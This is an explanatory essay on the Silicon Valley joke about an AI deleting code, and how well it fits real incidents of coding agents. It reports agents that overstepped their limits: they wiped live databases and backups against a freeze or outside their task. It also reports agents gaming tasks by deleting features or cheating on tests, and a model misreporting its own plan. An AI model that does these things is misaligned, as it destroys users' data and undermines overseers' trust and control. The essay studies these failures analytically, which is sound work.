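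The objection explains part of the cheating under loose instructions. Zhong and colleagues' loosest prompt required agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, and an agent could reasonably guess that the user cared more about the tests. The objection explains much less of GPT-5's 54 percent cheating rate on SWE-bench, where the prompt included a plain instruction to stop if the tests were wrong.

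METR attributes the gap between what models know and what they do to training, which rewards whatever gets a high score, and cheating often does. The tasks in its evaluations are probably more like the ones on which models learn to score highly than the ones on which they learn to follow instructions. In the recaps of "RussFest", Gilfoyle never asks Son of Anton whether he wanted the modules deleted. If it had answered no, that would have been some evidence that it hadn't misread him, but o3 also answered no about a plan it had just made.

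## How has the joke been used, and does it fit the incidents it is attached to?

People have mostly used the joke as a quip about coding agents that delete things. It fits the best-known deletions badly, because in most of them the agent was not following even the literal wording of a request. It is a much better fit for a November 2026 experiment in which agents told to fix the problems in a new feature often deleted the feature.

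### Recaps, comments and threads

The few documented uses of the joke are recaps, comments, forum threads and an article about one of those threads. No known lecture, talk or research paper uses the scene to teach specification gaming.

The earliest is Morrow's recap, published in the Daily Post, a Palo Alto newspaper, the day after the episode. Morrow asked whether the AI was at fault, and also contrasted the "whole institutes" that study how to deploy AI responsibly with Pied Piper, which uses AI for any job it lacks the staff to do. On this reading, the joke is more about a company in a hurry than about a badly worded request.

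After the finale, Gordon Worley recommended the show on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He listed "AI that Goodharts" among its themes but didn't mention the deleted code. He was thinking mainly of the last few episodes, where he considered Goodhart's law pivotal to the plot. He compared the ending to the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Worley hoped the show would make people admire those who give up personal gain to keep others safe, though he expected only a small effect.

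By 2025, programmers were applying the joke to their own tools. AI Newspaper Today's *HBO's Silicon Valley Predicted AI Coding Tools a Decade Early* describes a Reddit thread from June of that year, titled "Silicon Valley was always 10 years ahead of its time", which received 2,565 upvotes. One user wrote about "having Claude repeatedly delete code because it doesn't work", and another joked, "No code, no bugs." Neither comment refers to a particular incident. The scene, then five and a half years old, was hardly a prediction, because GenProg had been deleting faulty code since at least 2012.

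The article also changes the story. In its version, the AI deletes a programmer's code because the code doesn't work, while he watches in horror. In the recaps, Gilfoyle finds the modules already gone and guesses that the AI was getting rid of bugs. The difference matters because throwing out code that doesn't work can be good engineering.

The fan on Lemmy who misremembered when Gilfoyle speaks his line was probably reacting to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Someone replying in the thread warned that even a minor AWS failure could cut off emergency calls. The fan's comment got about 180 upvotes.

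The show's makers have also claimed some foresight, but not for this scene. Judge told The Ankler in 2026 that people may find the series "more relevant now" because of AI, in a conversation that discussed the finale at length. Berg said the show's premise was that people in the technology industry claimed to be improving the world while enriching themselves, but that nobody is "even pretending anymore".

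### Deletions that nobody asked for

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a Financial Times report that the Amazon outage happened in December after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. Amazon has called the outage a "user error". Nolan doesn't report what the engineers asked Kiro to do or whether it deleted anything, so we can't tell whether Gilfoyle's joke fits the outage.

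In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent several days building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent's instruction file included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Hackaday recounts that the agent then ran a command that wiped the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had started automatically separating development databases from live ones.

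Lemkin had asked for no changes, and the agent made them anyway, so this was not specification gaming of that instruction. Doing nothing, which is usually the degenerate solution, would have been the right way to obey him.

A Hackaday reader identified a different problem, which is that Lemkin thought he was setting a hard limit but the agent could override it. His freeze was a sentence in a file, and the agent could still change the database. Masad's remedy removes some of that ability without changing the wording of the freeze.

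Excessive access was also a large part of the problem at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database*, Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. A news story reposted as *Embrace the future, luddites* adds that the agent had hit a barrier and acted on its own.

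An agent that deletes something when it meets an obstacle resembles Son of Anton, but destroying the live database does not complete a task in staging, and none of these accounts describes the task as finished afterwards. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors" in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, as copied by a member of a FreeBSD forum. Another member put some of the blame on whoever had given an agent enough control to delete the backups as well.

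When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated, and Crane's title refers to that list. Replit's agent likewise told Lemkin that it had "violated the user directive". Such statements can help show which rules an agent had been given, but they are weak evidence of why it broke them, because the agent wrote them afterwards in answer to an unhappy user. One forum member read about the confession and still wanted to know why the agent had deleted the data. Gilfoyle is more careful than people who take these confessions at face value, because he offers a guess and admits that he can't check it.

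### Deletions of the wrong thing

In other incidents, deleting something was part of the job. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a new website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which parts of the system were real and which were safe to delete. It was supposed to remove duplicates, but it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment before publication.

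The cause is less clear for Antigravity, a Google coding tool that reportedly emptied a user's D: drive in late 2025. Programmers argued about it in a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage. The command they discussed was meant to delete one folder deep inside the user's project, apparently a cache of temporary files. An early theory was that the agent had left out the quotation marks around a path with spaces in it, so Windows cut the path short and deleted the whole drive. But someone tried the command and found that it would delete at most one top-level folder. Another commenter suggested that the agent had failed to delete the cache, tried the folder above it, failed again, and kept moving up until it reached the drive itself.

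A third pointed out that the theory about spaces seemed to come from the agent's answers to leading questions, and that nobody could settle the matter without a record of the deletion. Several blamed the user, and one of them said the user had turned on a "Turbo" mode that runs commands without asking. Google's terms, as quoted in the thread, make users "solely responsible" for what the agent does.

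Emptying the drive did clear the cache, so in a sense the agent met the request as literally as Son of Anton may have. But deleting only the cache would have met it just as well, so deleting the rest had no advantage. A mistaken command is the more likely explanation unless deletion has some advantage over the intended repair, as it does in Gilfoyle's guess.

### Deleting the new feature

The agents in Wynter's experiment (*Fixed or Deleted?*, 2026) did have something to gain. Wynter took 25 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from copies of ten open-source projects. Each added a small feature, and Wynter planted 31 defects among them. Many of the defects broke a project rule that wasn't evident from the code, such as which part of the program may depend on which. Three Claude models then reviewed each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems it introduced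 and keep the change minimal.

Wynter counted a feature as deleted if the defects were gone but so was the content of a file the pull request had added, or if the agent had reversed a renaming that was the request's only purpose. The table shows how each model's 125 runs ended.

| Model | Defects repaired | Feature deleted | Defect still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 13 | 77 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59 | 31 | 35 |
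| Fable 5.1 | 56 | 44 | 25 |

Wynter calls these deletions specification gaming. If the faulty code is new, deleting it is the quickest way to fix, "in a literal sense", the problems that the pull request introduced. This resembles Gilfoyle's guess about Son of Anton on a smaller scale, but here readers can check the wording of the instruction because Wynter published it.

The agents may still have had other reasons for deleting code. They couldn't compile it or run tests, which may have made a rewrite seem riskier than a deletion. Wynter also gave them five pull requests with no defects, and Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of its 25 runs on those. Nothing needed repairing, so it can't have been avoiding a difficult repair. Some of its 44 other deletions may have come from overzealous reviewing too.

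Wynter then gave the agents reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's own company, which located each defect and described what a repair should achieve. With these reports alone, Sonnet deleted the feature in 29 runs, compared with 31 before. Once the checker also warned the agents when a file from the pull request had disappeared, Sonnet's deletions fell to 2. Fable's fell from 17 to 0, and 116 of its 125 runs now ended with code that compiled and kept the feature. The agents had evidently been deleting many features they could repair. We would expect this change if they were gaming the request, although Wynter has a commercial interest in the result.

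The warning covered only missing files, so it didn't apply when one Haiku run emptied a file instead of deleting it. Across the study, 21 apparent repairs kept the file but removed what it had been added to do, usually a data check. These resemble the partial deletions in the invented example of the 200 tests.

### The scene as a teaching example

The scene is an appealing way to introduce specification gaming because it is short and funny, and readers don't need to know how to program to see what went wrong. It also shows how a request can leave out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention.

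The joke's main weakness as a comparison is that nobody could mistake Son of Anton's result for a success. When an agent deletes a failing test, the program still runs and every remaining test passes, so the user may learn of the bug only when a customer runs into it. Even researchers can miss a deletion if they check only whether the defects are gone. By that measure, Fable would have beaten Sonnet in Wynter's study, 80 percent to 72. Counting only real repairs, Sonnet was slightly ahead, 47 percent to 45.

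An example from another discussion on Worley's page illustrates this hidden kind of failure better. Someone arguing with him about Goodhart's law imagined a campaign to reduce mosquitoes in the United States, guided by rough counts from each county. Errors in the counts would waste some money, but the number of mosquitoes would still fall. If the campaign bribed the surveyors to report low counts, the figures would improve even if the number of mosquitoes did not fall. This example is less funny than the deletion joke but as easy to follow, and a student who has heard it might be more suspicious of a perfect test result.

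The joke can also mislead people about real incidents by suggesting that the user should always have worded the request more carefully. Better wording might have helped with Wynter's agents, whose instructions didn't tell them to keep the feature. It would have done little for Lemkin, whose instruction was already plain. He needed an agent that couldn't reach the live database. Grigorev needed to review the list of planned deletions before the agent carried them out.

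A teacher could avoid some of these problems by making up the instruction that the recaps leave out, then asking the class how Gilfoyle would have found out if the AI had deleted only the tests. GenProg's empty list is probably the better example for explaining the mechanism, because it takes no longer to tell than the joke and the class can see exactly what the tests checked.
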